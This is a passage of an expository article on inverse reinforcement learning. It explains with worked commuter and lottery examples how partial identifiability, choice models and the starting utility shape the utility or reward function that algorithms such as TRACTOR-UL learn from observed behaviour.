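# How the starting point and the limits of identifiability shape utility functions learned from behaviour

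## Learning a utility function from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers what an agent wants from what it does. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a numerical reward and searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave an early formal statement of the problem. Economists had long been working on nearly the same problem under another name, inferring people's preferences from the choices they make over time (Rawat and Rust, 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). The uses of inverse reinforcement learning range from predicting a taxi driver's route to teaching a model helicopter a skilled pilot's manoeuvres.

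Most of this work assumes that the agent cares only about average results. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) drop that assumption in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* and try to learn the agent's attitude to risk as well.

### Environment, reward and utility

A commuter can reach the office by two routes, in an example adapted from Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The direct train takes 50 minutes. The other route takes 20 minutes to an interchange, then 20 more if the commuter catches the connection or 60 more if not. The commuter catches it four mornings in five.

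The environment is a Markov decision process without its reward. It consists of the states (home, interchange on time, interchange late, office), the actions available in each, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, the starting state, and either a horizon or a discount factor. A horizon is a fixed number of steps, and a discount factor γ is a number below one that shrinks rewards the later they come. A policy is a rule for which action to take in each situation, or with what probability. Always taking the direct train is a policy, and so is tossing a coin at home. The reward function assigns a number to each state and action, here minus the minutes the action takes. The return is the sum of rewards over one run. It is −50 by the direct train and either −40 or −80 by the other route, with an average of −48, so a commuter who cares only about average travel time changes trains.

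Occupancy measures how often, with discounting, a policy visits each state and action:

η(s, a) = Σ_t γ^t · P(state s and action a at step t)

Without discounting, the policy of always changing trains has occupancy 1 for setting out from home, 0.8 for boarding on time and 0.2 for boarding late. Multiplying each occupancy by its reward and summing gives 1 × (−20) + 0.8 × (−20) + 0.2 × (−60) = −48, which is again the expected return. With γ = 0.9, the two later occupancies shrink to 0.72 and 0.18. In general, a policy's expected return is the sum of its occupancies multiplied by their rewards. The occupancies do not depend on the reward, and the sum is linear in it. For runs that never end, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, also multiply the occupancies by 1 − γ, so that they sum to one and can be read as shares of time.

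An average doesn't show how much returns vary, though, and some people would give up two minutes a day to never miss a connection. Lazzati and Metelli account for this with a second function, the utility function U, which turns a whole return into its value for the agent. Their agent picks the policy with the highest expected U(return). The reward function represents the task, and U represents the agent's attitude to risk. They require U to be continuous and strictly increasing, and they set its scale by fixing its values for a return of zero and for the largest possible return.

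In one of their examples, the choice is between a sure 50 euros and a gamble that pays either 150 euros or nothing. If the gamble pays 150 one time in three, both options average 50 euros. If we also fix U(0) = 0 and U(150) = 150, the gamble's expected utility is 50 for every utility function, and only the utility of the sure 50 euros depends on the curve's shape.

| Utility function | Value of the sure 50 | Value of the gamble | Choice |
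|---|---|---|---|
| Concave, U(x) = √(150x) | 86.6 | 50 | Sure 50 (risk-averse) |
| Linear, U(x) = x | 50 | 50 | Indifferent (risk-neutral) |
| Convex, U(x) = x²/150 | 16.7 | 50 | Gamble (risk-seeking) |

If U is linear, the model reduces to the standard one, in which only the expected return matters. If nothing in the environment is random, every increasing U ranks the outcomes in the same order, so the agent's behaviour is no evidence of its attitude to risk.

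When U is nonlinear, the best action can depend on how much the agent has already collected. Lazzati and Metelli expect most people to take the sure 50 if they have no money and to gamble if they already have 1,000 euros. Earlier models let the choice depend on the present state and perhaps the time, but not on past winnings. When they asked 15 lab members what they would do in a small five-step problem, 10 gave answers that varied with the money collected so far. The sample is small, but the earlier models cannot reproduce those 10 sets of answers.

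Equating risk attitude with the curvature of the utility function is an assumption from expected utility theory, the prevailing account of rational choice under uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) counts risk aversion among four major challenges to the theory.

The inverse problem has three forms, depending on which of the two functions the observer knows. If the observer knows the reward function, the task, which Lazzati and Metelli call utility learning, is to find the utility function. If the observer knows the utility function, the task is to find the reward function; with a linear utility, this is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. If the observer knows neither, the task is to find both. Lazzati and Metelli call this last form the most interesting and the most challenging, and they leave it for later work. It is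 hard because either function can explain the same choice. If the commuter always takes the slower direct train, they may dislike changing trains, which belongs in the reward function, or they may dislike not knowing when they will arrive, which belongs in the utility function.

### Three models of choice

Inferring preferences from behaviour requires an assumption about how preferences produce behaviour. According to Skalse and Abate, most algorithms assume one of three models. All three use the value of an action, Q*(s, a), which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards.

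The optimal model has the demonstrator (the agent whose behaviour the observer sees, "the expert" in most papers) take only the best actions:

π(a|s) > 0 only if a maximises Q*(s, a)

The soft-optimal model has the demonstrator maximise expected reward plus a bonus for randomness, with H the entropy of the action probabilities and α the weight of the bonus:

maximise E[ Σ_t γ^t ( r(s_t, a_t) + α H(π(s_t)) ) ], which gives π(a|s) = exp(Q_soft(s, a)/α) / Σ_b exp(Q_soft(s, b)/α)

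Here Q_soft is the counterpart of Q* that includes the bonuses still to come. The third model, Boltzmann rationality, has the demonstrator choose at random with weights that grow with the ordinary value of each action:

π(a|s) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q*(s, b))

For the commuter, changing trains is worth −48 and the direct train −50. Under the Boltzmann formula with β = 0.5, the commuter changes trains on 73% of mornings. The soft-optimal formula with α = 2 gives the same 73%, because the commuter has nothing more to decide after leaving home. The two models differ when later choices remain. The soft-optimal agent values the freedom to randomise later, while the Boltzmann agent weighs its current options as if it will make every later choice perfectly.

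The random models are appealing because people make mistakes. The soft-optimal model gives every action a nonzero probability, so an observer can treat a poor choice as a slip. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider this important for modelling humans. Rawat and Rust are less comfortable with taking the model literally, since it is unclear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy. Economists derive the same formula by assuming that the agent always chooses the best option but the observer sees only some of the agent's reasons. Both accounts give identical probabilities, so choice frequencies alone cannot show which is right.

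Any inference about reward depends a good deal on the assumed model of behaviour. Suppose a commuter changes trains on 73% of mornings. Under the optimal model, a commuter who uses both routes must value them equally. Under the soft-optimal model, the same behaviour implies that changing trains is better by two minutes' worth of reward if α = 2, and by four if α = 4. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, make the general point that researchers who start from the same behaviour but different models are trying to estimate different reward functions.

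### Many answers, and a procedure that returns one

Even with the model settled, the answer is rarely unique. Write J*(U) for the best expected utility anyone could attain in the environment under a candidate U, and J^E(U) for the expected utility of what the demonstrator actually does. Under the optimal model, the feasible set contains every candidate for which the two are equal:

feasible set = { U : J^E(U) = J*(U) }

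The definition for reward functions is the same, with r in place of U. In the lottery example, suppose the demonstrator takes the sure 50. The feasible set then contains every admissible utility function with U(50) ≥ 50, whatever its shape elsewhere. This includes the concave utility in the table and the linear one, under which the sure 50 and the lottery tie, but not the convex one.

More data of the same kind would not help, because an observer who watches the same person take the sure 50 a thousand times learns nothing from the last 999 choices. Partial identifiability means that even unlimited data of a given kind leaves more than one function in the feasible set. *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces back to a 1998 paper by Stuart Russell the observation that perfect information about optimal behaviour does not uniquely determine the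 reward. The simplest example is a reward of zero everywhere, which is consistent with any behaviour because it makes every policy optimal.

Membership in the feasible set is a yes-or-no matter, which is awkward when the observer has only a finite sample of behaviour and has to estimate both sides of the equation. Lazzati and colleagues replace it with a matter of degree. Non-compatibility is the expected utility that the demonstrator would lose, under a candidate U, by behaving as observed instead of optimally:

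C(U) = J*(U) − J^E(U)

The non-compatibility C of a utility function is zero if the function is in the feasible set and positive otherwise. Under the convex utility, a person who takes the sure 50 gets a utility of 16.7, while the gamble has an expected utility of 50, so C = 33.3. An observer can then accept every utility function whose C is below some tolerance. Multiplying U by ten also multiplies C by ten, so values of C are meaningful only on a fixed scale, which is one reason to fix the two end points.

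*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) sets out the template that most methods follow to find a function that fits. The procedure begins with a guess, called the starting utility or starting reward. It solves the decision problem under that guess to find the behaviour the guess implies, compares this with the observed behaviour, and adjusts the guess to shrink the difference. It repeats these steps until the difference is small enough. Methods differ in how they measure the difference and how they adjust the guess. For the soft-optimal case, Gleave and Toyer describe a procedure that alternates between computing the exact best policy for the current reward and taking one small step on the reward's weights. Solving the decision problem usually takes the most computation, because the procedure has to solve it again for every new guess.

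In a worked example with the lottery, the demonstrator takes the sure 50, and the loop raises U(50) by 10 whenever the current guess implies gambling. The convex utility, with U(50) = 16.7, implies gambling, so a loop that starts there raises the value to 26.7, 36.7, 46.7 and then 56.7, where the sure 50 becomes the better option and the loop stops. If the loop starts from the concave utility, with U(50) = 86.6, it stops without changing anything because that utility already implies the observed choice.

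Both results have a non-compatibility of exactly zero, and further observations of this choice could not distinguish them. But they give different predictions for other choices. If the same person is offered a sure 50 or an even chance of 150, a gamble worth 75 on this scale, the first learned utility predicts that the person will gamble, and the second predicts that the person will take the sure 50.

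Procedures without a starting guess have the same difficulty. When many functions fit the same behaviour equally well, the result depends on how the procedure selects among them. Kim and colleagues note that a solver given only the constraints defining the feasible set may return a reward that is equal everywhere, depending on its objective or its rule for breaking ties.

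## Which utilities and rewards a demonstration leaves open

How much two learned functions can differ depends on the size of the feasible set, which one can calculate exactly in small problems.

### One choice between two lotteries

Lazzati and Metelli give an example in which the demonstrator's first action decides everything that matters. The largest possible return is 2, so the scale is U(0) = 0 and U(2) = 2. Each of two actions leads to a lottery over returns:

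| Return | Chance under the chosen action | Chance under the rejected action |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Under the optimal model, a utility function is consistent with this choice if the chosen lottery has at least as much expected utility as the rejected one:

0.1 U(2) + 0.5 U(1.5) + 0.4 U(1) ≥ 0.8 U(1.5) + 0.2 U(1)

Both lotteries contain at least a 0.5 chance of 1.5 and a 0.2 chance of 1, and these common parts cancel. What remains is 0.1 U(2) + 0.2 U(1) ≥ 0.3 U(1.5). Putting in U(2) = 2 and multiplying by ten gives a single constraint:

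3U(1.5) ≤ 2 + 2U(1)

In other words, the demonstrator likes a one-in-three chance of 2 (and otherwise 1) at least as much as a sure 1.5. The chosen lottery has a lower average return than the alternative (1.35 against 1.40), so the linear utility fails the test.

We can see how much the constraint leaves open by plotting U(1) on the horizontal axis and U(1.5) on the vertical axis. Before observing a choice, we know only that U increases, so 0 < U(1) < U(1.5) < 2. The points that satisfy this fill a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2). The constraint keeps only the part below the straight line from (0, ⅔) to (2, 2). This is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (0, ⅔) and (2, 2), and it has one third of the original area. Plotting the utilities differently could change this fraction.

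Utilities within the region can be very different. One has U(1) = 0.2 and U(1.5) = 0.5, and another has U(1) = 1.2 and U(1.5) = 1.4. If the demonstrator can choose between a sure return of 1 and a coin flip between 0 and 2, the first utility predicts the coin flip and the second predicts the sure return. The coin flip has an expected utility of 1 under every candidate, because the scale fixes the utilities of both outcomes. Lazzati and Metelli prove that such disagreements can arise when only the transition probabilities change, and when only the reward function changes.

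The region describes U only at returns of 1 and 1.5. No action in the example gives a return of 0.5 or 1.2, so even an observer who knew U(1) and U(1.5) exactly could place U(0.5) anywhere between 0 and U(1), and U(1.2) anywhere between U(1) and U(1.5). Assuming that U is continuous hardly narrows these ranges, because a continuous function can rise arbitrarily steeply between two points.

Limiting how steep U can be helps more. For their learning algorithms, Lazzati and Metelli assume that U changes by at most L times the change in return. If L = 2, the utility can rise by at most 1 between returns of 1.5 and 2, so U(1.5) must be at least 1. The region then shrinks to a triangle with corners at (0.5, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 2), which has three eighths of the previous area. But the observer has to assume this limit, because nothing the demonstrator did supports it.

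Larger environments add more constraints of the same form. A policy's expected utility is the sum of the values of U at the possible returns, weighted by their probabilities, so each alternative policy the demonstrator could have followed adds one linear inequality on U. The feasible set therefore has flat sides, and any weighted average of two utility functions in the set is also in it.

Many of these inequalities are uninformative, though. In another of Lazzati and Metelli's examples, three actions lead with certainty to returns of 0, 1 and 2, and the demonstrator takes the action that leads to 2. Every increasing utility is consistent with this choice. One utility in the feasible set can assign 0.1 to the return of 1, which the demonstrator turned down, while another assigns 1.1, a difference of half the scale.

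### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

Suppose instead that the demonstrator cares only about average returns and the observer has to find the reward function. The observer now has an unknown number for every state and action, and can change those numbers in several ways without changing the behaviour they imply.

The simplest change is to add a constant to every reward. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, and so does a reward of seven everywhere if all runs have the same length. When runs never end, adding c to every reward raises the value of every policy by the same amount, c/(1 − γ). *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, notes that constant shifts are harmless only if the horizon is fixed or something else controls the length of a run.

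The commuter from the previous section shows why. The direct train takes one action and is worth −50, while changing trains takes two actions and is worth −48 on average. If reaching the office ends the run, subtracting 5 from the reward of every action makes the direct train worth −55 and changing worth −58, so the commuter now prefers the direct train.

The observer can also multiply all rewards by a positive number. Multiplying them by ten multiplies the value of every policy by ten, so the best policies remain the best. However, rescaling changes the behaviour of a soft-optimal demonstrator, because larger rewards make the bonus for randomness relatively less important and the choices less random. According to the same review, rescaling is invisible only if the observer rescales the noise too. Multiplying both the reward and the bonus weight α by ten leaves all the choice probabilities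 unchanged. If the observer knows α, the scale is no longer ambiguous.

Potential shaping is a much larger source of ambiguity. Ng, Harada and Russell described it in 1999, and engineers use it to guide a learning agent with intermediate rewards. It starts from any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. The shaped reward adds the discounted expected potential of the next state and subtracts the potential of the present one:

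r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[Φ(s′) | s, a] − Φ(s)

The proof that this leaves behaviour alone is short. Follow the agent through T steps and add up the extra terms, using the states it actually reaches:

Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} γ^t ( γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t) ) = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

Almost everything cancels, because the potential of each intermediate state enters once with a plus sign when the agent arrives and once with a minus sign when it leaves. If the run never ends and Φ is bounded, γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s_0) remains. Using the expected next state in place of the actual one makes no difference to the average. So for every policy π,

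V′^π(s_0) = V^π(s_0) − Φ(s_0)

The shift depends on the starting state, not the policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The entropy bonus doesn't involve the reward, so the soft-optimal policy is also unchanged. The Boltzmann policy is unchanged too, because every Q*(s, a) in a given state falls by the same Φ(s).

When runs end after finitely many steps, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) does not vanish, so a policy could gain by finishing in a state with a high potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives the standard remedy of setting the potential of every terminal state to zero.

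In the commuter's problem, let Φ be −20 for reaching the interchange on time, −60 for reaching it late, and zero at home and at the office. Without discounting, the shaped rewards are:

| Action | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Take the direct train | −50 | −50 |
| Set out for the interchange | −20 | −48 |
| Board the second train on time | −20 | 0 |
| Board the second train late | −60 | 0 |

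Changing trains is still worth −48 on average. The original reward gives a large penalty for a missed connection, whereas the shaped reward gives none and puts the entire penalty on setting out. If the commuter cares only about averages, no record of which route they take could distinguish the two rewards.

The return from changing trains is −40 or −80 under the original reward, but −48 every morning under the shaped one, because the formula uses the expected potential of the next state. Shaping therefore keeps the average return but removes the risk. A commuter with a sufficiently concave utility function would take the direct train under the original reward and change trains under the shaped one, so shaping of this form can change what the agent does in Lazzati and Metelli's model. It would be harmless there if the reward could depend on the state actually reached and Φ were zero at the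 start and the end, because every run would then keep its return.

### What a soft-optimal policy determines

Shaping shows that the feasible set is at least as large as the set of potentials. For soft-optimal demonstrators, Cao and colleagues prove that it is no larger. Their theorem takes a policy π that gives every action a positive probability, along with known transition probabilities, a known discount factor below one and a known bonus weight α. For any function v on the states, exactly one reward makes π soft-optimal and has v as its value function:

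r(s, a) = α log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′) | s, a]

Half of the proof shows that every reward that explains the policy must have the theorem's form, with the reward's own soft value function as v. The soft value of a state is v(s) = α log Σ_b exp(Q_soft(s, b)/α), so the soft-optimal formula from the previous section can be rewritten as α log π(a|s) = Q_soft(s, a) − v(s). Since Q_soft(s, a) is the immediate reward plus γ E[v(s′) | s, a], solving for the reward gives the theorem's formula.

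The other half shows that v can be any function. If r is defined by the formula for a chosen v, then r(s, a) + γ E[v(s′) | s, a] equals α log π(a|s) + v(s). Substituting this into the expression for the soft value gives v(s) + α log Σ_a π(a|s), which equals v(s) because the probabilities sum to one. So v satisfies the equation that defines the soft value under r. That equation has only one solution when γ is below one, so v is the soft value under r.

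If two rewards come from the value functions v₁ and v₂, the second is the first plus potential shaping with Φ = v₁ − v₂. A soft-optimal policy thus determines the reward up to shaping. Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With 10 states and 3 actions, the reward consists of 30 numbers, but the policy has only 20 independent probabilities, two per state, because the three in each state must sum to one. This leaves 10 numbers free, one for each state.

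*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains the gap by showing that choice probabilities depend only on the differences in value between the actions in a state, so raising all the values equally does not change the probabilities. For the commuter who changes trains on 73% of mornings, the two-minute advantage found earlier (2 × ln(0.73/0.27), with α = 2) could come from a shorter first leg, an easier connection, or any mixture of the two.

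Setting v to zero everywhere gives the simplest reward in the feasible set, r(s, a) = α log π(a|s). For the commuter, this reward is −0.63 for changing trains, −2.63 for the direct train and zero for everything afterwards. Every future state then has the same value, so looking ahead doesn't affect the agent's choice. According to Cao and colleagues, many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume a short-sighted demonstrator of this sort. The theorem explains why such methods can fit the data perfectly well even when the demonstrator is not short-sighted, so a good fit is no evidence of short-sightedness.

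Economists had the result first, for dynamic discrete choice models, in which people choose repeatedly among a few options for reasons the researcher only partly observes. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that these models match the soft-optimal model exactly for α = 1 if the unobserved influences are independent, mean-zero draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right.

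Because the two models coincide, any limit on what choices can reveal in one applies to the other. Kang credits the result to Magnac and Thesmar, who proved in 2002 that two reward functions with the same choice probabilities differ only by a potential, and cites Rust's 1994 work in the same discussion. Machine-learning researchers reached it through reward shaping, a tool for training agents. The general characterisation for soft-optimal policies followed nearly two decades after Magnac and Thesmar's.

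Econometricians usually handle the ambiguity by assuming that the reward of one action in each state is known, which fixes the one free number per state. Kang explains that in Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, that action is replacing the engine, whose cost is specified in the model rather than estimated. Kang calls this a normalisation and not a restriction, since it can accommodate any observed behaviour. But this also means that the behaviour cannot show whether the assumed rewards are right.

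### Why flawless behaviour reveals less

Under these models, a strictly optimal agent, which never makes mistakes, is the least informative demonstrator. It shows only which action is best in each state, which gives the observer an inequality. A soft-optimal agent takes every action with some frequency, and these frequencies give an equation for how much better one action is than another.

If the commuter chooses optimally and changes trains every morning, changing may be better by two minutes or by two hours, or the two routes may be exactly tied. Cao and colleagues note that a strictly optimal agent will typically use a single action in each state, and that its choice does not vary smoothly with the reward. The reward can change a lot without affecting behaviour, until it crosses a threshold and the behaviour changes abruptly.

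The feasible set for an optimal demonstrator therefore contains all the shaped versions of the true reward and many other rewards. Cao and colleagues mention rewards that are positive for the observed action in each state and zero for every other action. If the positive number is the same in every state, such a reward can explain any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. If the numbers differ, the agent might give up a small reward now to reach a state with a larger one. A reward of this kind only restates the behaviour. If a driver brakes at a crossing, it assigns one point to braking there, but an engineer could not learn from it why the driver brakes.

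Ng and colleagues' result on shaping holds in every environment, as long as the shaping term is calculated from the state that the agent actually reaches. These other rewards lack that property. A reward for the observed actions, for example, would still favour them after a change in the train timetable had made them foolish.

The same contrast applies to the two lotteries. Lazzati and Metelli assume a strictly optimal demonstrator, and one choice left a triangle of utilities. Suppose that the demonstrator instead chose at random according to the soft-optimal formula, with a known α, and picked the first lottery with frequency p. The inequality would become an equation:

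0.2 + 0.2 U(1) − 0.3 U(1.5) = α ln( p/(1 − p) )

The triangle would shrink to a line segment. This large gain depends on the model of mistakes as much as on the data. With the wrong α, the observer would get a different line segment, just as narrow, and could not detect the error from the observed frequency.

### Situations the demonstrator never reaches

The results so far on soft-optimal policies assume that the observer knows the policy in every state. Cao and colleagues justify this by supposing that the agent can get from any state to any other, so a long enough record eventually covers them all. If the agent cannot reach some states, they note, the observer learns nothing about the rewards there.

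Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state this exactly for very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones such as the position of a robot arm. They consider runs of a fixed length, in which rewards and potentials may change from step to step and the potential after the last step is zero. Two rewards produce the same distribution of soft-optimal runs if and only if they differ by potential shaping plus an arbitrary change to the reward in situations that the agent encounters with probability zero.

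Every soft-optimal policy gives some probability to all the available actions, so the same situations have probability zero whichever policy is used. In a continuous space, any single point usually has probability zero, so the observer can change the reward at one exact position of the robot arm, or at a thousand of them, without affecting the distribution of runs.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour distinguish this from the case in which an observer knows the action probabilities everywhere, including in states the agent never visits. In that case, two rewards that give the same probabilities can differ only by shaping. A real record of behaviour contains runs rather than a complete policy, so an observer faces the larger ambiguity in practice.

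They also give a test for pure shaping. A reward function is pure shaping exactly when, under every policy and in every state, each action has the same value as the state itself. An agent facing only such a reward would have no reason to prefer one action to another, so adding it to another reward adds no preference between actions.

A strictly optimal demonstrator can leave much more of the environment unvisited, because it never takes an inferior action and so never reaches the states that only such actions lead to. Lazzati and Metelli show that the feasible set of utilities depends only on comparisons between actions at the combinations of state, time and accumulated return that the demonstrator reaches with positive probability. The rest of the environment still matters a little, because it affects how good the rejected actions are at those combinations.

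Take a commuter who always rides the direct train. Suppose the observer knows that this train is worth −50 and that the first leg of the other route is worth −20, but does not know how the commuter feels about the second leg. Let x be the reward for boarding the second train on time and y the reward for boarding it late. The observed choice requires −20 + 0.8x + 0.2y to be no greater than −50, which gives

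0.8x + 0.2y ≤ −30

Both x = −30, y = −30 and x = −10, y = −200 satisfy this. The first pair of values describes someone to whom a missed connection makes no difference, and the second describes someone who finds the second leg easy on a good day but dreads missing the connection. Both people would take the direct train every morning, so the observer would never see either of them at the interchange.

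## How one algorithm turns a starting utility into a learned one

Lazzati and Metelli designed the algorithm TRACTOR-UL (short for "extractor for utility learning") to pick a single utility function out of the feasible set. An analyst supplies a starting utility, and the algorithm adjusts it until the demonstrator's behaviour is close to optimal under it. Their other algorithm, CATY-UL, estimates whether a given utility's non-compatibility is below a chosen tolerance, and it has no starting point because it doesn't search.

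TRACTOR-UL takes the reward function, recorded runs of the demonstrator in one or more environments, and estimates of the transition probabilities from sampling every action equally often in every state and at every step. The analyst also sets the spacing of a grid of returns, a step size α, the number of iterations T, and a limit L on how steep the utility can be.

### The steps of the algorithm

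A computer can't store a separate utility for every possible return, so the algorithm keeps only the values on a grid of evenly spaced returns, such as 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. This loses the starting utility's shape between grid points. If the demonstrator's return falls between two grid points, the algorithm divides the observation between them. A return of 1.3 counts as 0.4 of an observation at 1 and 0.6 of an observation at 1.5, which preserves the average. The algorithm also rounds each reward to the grid so that sums of rewards stay on it. Without this rounding, the number of possible returns could grow exponentially with the horizon.

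The algorithm then finds the best policy for the current utility. Because the best action can depend on the reward already collected, the algorithm uses an enlarged state that records both this amount and where the agent is. In the enlarged problem, the agent receives nothing until the last step, when it receives U(total return). This is an ordinary decision problem, which the algorithm solves by working backwards from the last step. If two actions tie, it keeps one of them. In the first iteration, the starting utility influences the correction only through this policy, so two starting utilities with the same best policy get the same first correction, even if their shapes differ.

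Next, the algorithm simulates the policy K times and records how often each return occurs. It subtracts the demonstrator's frequencies from these:

g_t(y) = η_t(y) − η^E(y)

Here η_t(y) is the share of simulated runs with return y, and η^E(y) is the demonstrator's share. If there are several environments, the algorithm adds up their differences. The difference shows how to change the utility, because non-compatibility is a sum over returns:

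C(U) = Σ_y U(y) ( η*(y) − η^E(y) )

where η* is the return distribution of the best policy under U. If the best policy produces a return more often than the demonstrator does, lowering the utility of that return reduces C. If the demonstrator produces it more often, raising its utility reduces C. The algorithm does both at once by moving from U_t to U_t − α g_t. When neither of them ever produces a return, the difference there is zero, and the step leaves the utility of that return where it was.

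The new list of numbers may no longer be a sensible utility function. It might fall somewhere, or have the wrong value at the top. The algorithm therefore replaces it with the closest list, in ordinary Euclidean distance, that satisfies three conditions:

- the utility is 0 for a return of 0 and equals the largest possible return at the top of the grid;
- it never decreases;
- it rises by at most L times the change in return.

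This replacement is called projection, and the lists that satisfy the conditions form the search set. Lazzati and Metelli's model requires a strictly increasing utility, but they allow flat stretches in this set because otherwise a closest list might not exist. They state a steepness limit for every pair of grid points, though the limits for neighbouring points imply the rest.

After T iterations, the algorithm returns the average of all the utilities it has used:

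U_{t+1} = Π( U_t − α g_t ),  Û = (1/T) Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} U_t

with Π standing for projection. The starting utility U_0 is one of the T terms, so its direct weight is only 1/T. But it is also present in all the others, since each of them is the starting utility plus the corrections made so far.

### Three runs on the two-lottery problem

The two-lottery problem is small enough to work through by hand. The numbers below come from applying the update rule directly and do not appear in Lazzati and Metelli's paper. The grid is 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, the steepness limit is L = 2, and the return distributions are exact. The three starting utilities are the concave √(2G), the linear G and the convex G²/2, where G is the return. All three equal 0 at G = 0 and 2 at G = 2.

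None of the three satisfies the constraint 3U(1.5) ≤ 2 + 2U(1), so under each of them the best policy takes the lottery that the demonstrator rejected. All three runs therefore begin with the same correction:

| Return | Best policy | Demonstrator | Difference | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 | +0.2α |
| 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | +0.3 | −0.3α |
| 2 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1α |

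Projection sets U(2) back to 2 and, if the step is small, changes nothing else. The pair (U(1), U(1.5)) therefore moves in the direction (0.2, −0.3) as long as the constraint is violated. Once the constraint holds, the best policy is the demonstrator's own, so the difference is zero and the utility stops changing.

If the steps are very small, the run stops right at the boundary of the feasible set. For the linear start, 3U(1.5) − 2U(1) − 2 begins at 0.5. Each unit of accumulated step size reduces it by 3 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.3, so it reaches zero after a total of 0.5/1.3 ≈ 0.385. By then U(1) has risen to 1 + 0.2 × 0.385 ≈ 1.077, and U(1.5) has fallen to 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.385 ≈ 1.385. The other two runs work the same way:

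| Starting utility | (U(1), U(1.5)) at the start | Non-compatibility at the start | (U(1), U(1.5)) at the end | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √(2G) | (1.414, 1.732) | 0.037 | (1.471, 1.647) | 0.102 |
| G | (1, 1.5) | 0.050 | (1.077, 1.385) | 0.139 |
| G²/2 | (0.5, 1.125) | 0.038 | (0.558, 1.038) | 0.104 |

All three learned utilities have a non-compatibility of zero, but they are almost as far apart as the starting utilities were. The gap between the highest and lowest values of U(1) only shrinks from 0.914 to 0.913. The first two learned utilities favour a sure return of 1 over a coin flip between 0 and 2, and the third favours the coin flip. The linear utility was indifferent between these options until the algorithm adjusted it to fit a demonstration that involved neither of them.

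Two combinations of U(1) and U(1.5) separate what the data contributed from what the starting utility contributed. Each step changes 3U(1) + 2U(1.5) by 3 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.3 = 0, so this combination keeps its starting value throughout the run, which is 7.71 for the concave start, 6 for the linear one and 3.75 for the convex one. The demonstrator's choice lowers 3U(1.5) − 2U(1) to 2 in all three runs. These two equations determine the learned values of U(1) and U(1.5), one coming from the behaviour and the other from the starting utility.

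The starting function has even more influence at a return of 0.5. Neither lottery ever pays 0.5, so U(0.5) stays at 1, 0.5 or 0.125, depending on which function the analyst started with.

### Why each run stops at the nearest consistent utility

The direction (0.2, −0.3) is perpendicular to the boundary line 3U(1.5) = 2 + 2U(1), so each run takes the shortest path to the boundary and ends at the feasible utility nearest to its start. A start strictly inside the feasible set is its own nearest point, and the algorithm returns it unchanged. For example, an analyst who begins with U(1) = 1.2 and U(1.5) = 1.4 gets those values back, because the best policy already matches the demonstrator's and every difference is zero.

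Simulation adds some noise. With K = 10,000 simulated runs, the estimated frequency of an outcome with probability one half has a standard error of 0.005, so even a utility that fits perfectly drifts a little. A tie on the boundary, where both lotteries are optimal, can also move the utility. If the algorithm happens to keep the rejected lottery, it takes another step into the region.

Similar results are well known for systems of linear equations with many solutions. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) shows that if gradient descent on a squared error reaches a solution, it reaches the one closest to its starting point. *Entropic Mirror Descent for Linear Systems* (2025) explains that this happens because every correction is a combination of the equations' coefficients. The part of the starting point perpendicular to all those coefficients therefore never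 changes, just as 3U(1) + 2U(1.5) never changed above.

Which solution is nearest, though, depends on how one measures distance. TRACTOR-UL uses the squared differences between utilities at the grid points, which is convenient, but nothing in the demonstrator's behaviour supports this choice over others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes mirror descent, a variant of gradient descent that ends at the nearest solution under a different measure, such as one based on entropy.

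Suppose instead that the analyst described the utility by how much it increases from a return of 0 to 1 and from 1 to 1.5. The linear start has increases of 1 and 0.5. The constraint becomes (first increase) + 3 × (second increase) ≤ 2, and the nearest point that satisfies it has increases of 0.95 and 0.35. This gives U(1) = 0.95 and U(1.5) = 1.30, compared with 1.077 and 1.385 before. The new values predict the coin flip, while the earlier ones predict the sure return of 1, even though only the coordinates changed and the starting utility and data stayed the same. An analyst who wants to know how much a result depends on the start therefore has to consider the coordinates as well.

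### Large steps, several constraints and finer grids

*Characterizing Implicit Bias* notes that when gradient descent solves linear equations, the step size does not affect which solution it reaches. The utility that TRACTOR-UL learns can depend on the step size, because a demonstrator's choices give inequalities instead of equations. The correction does not shrink as the utility approaches the boundary of the region that satisfies these inequalities, so a large step can carry the utility well past the boundary, and nothing brings it back.

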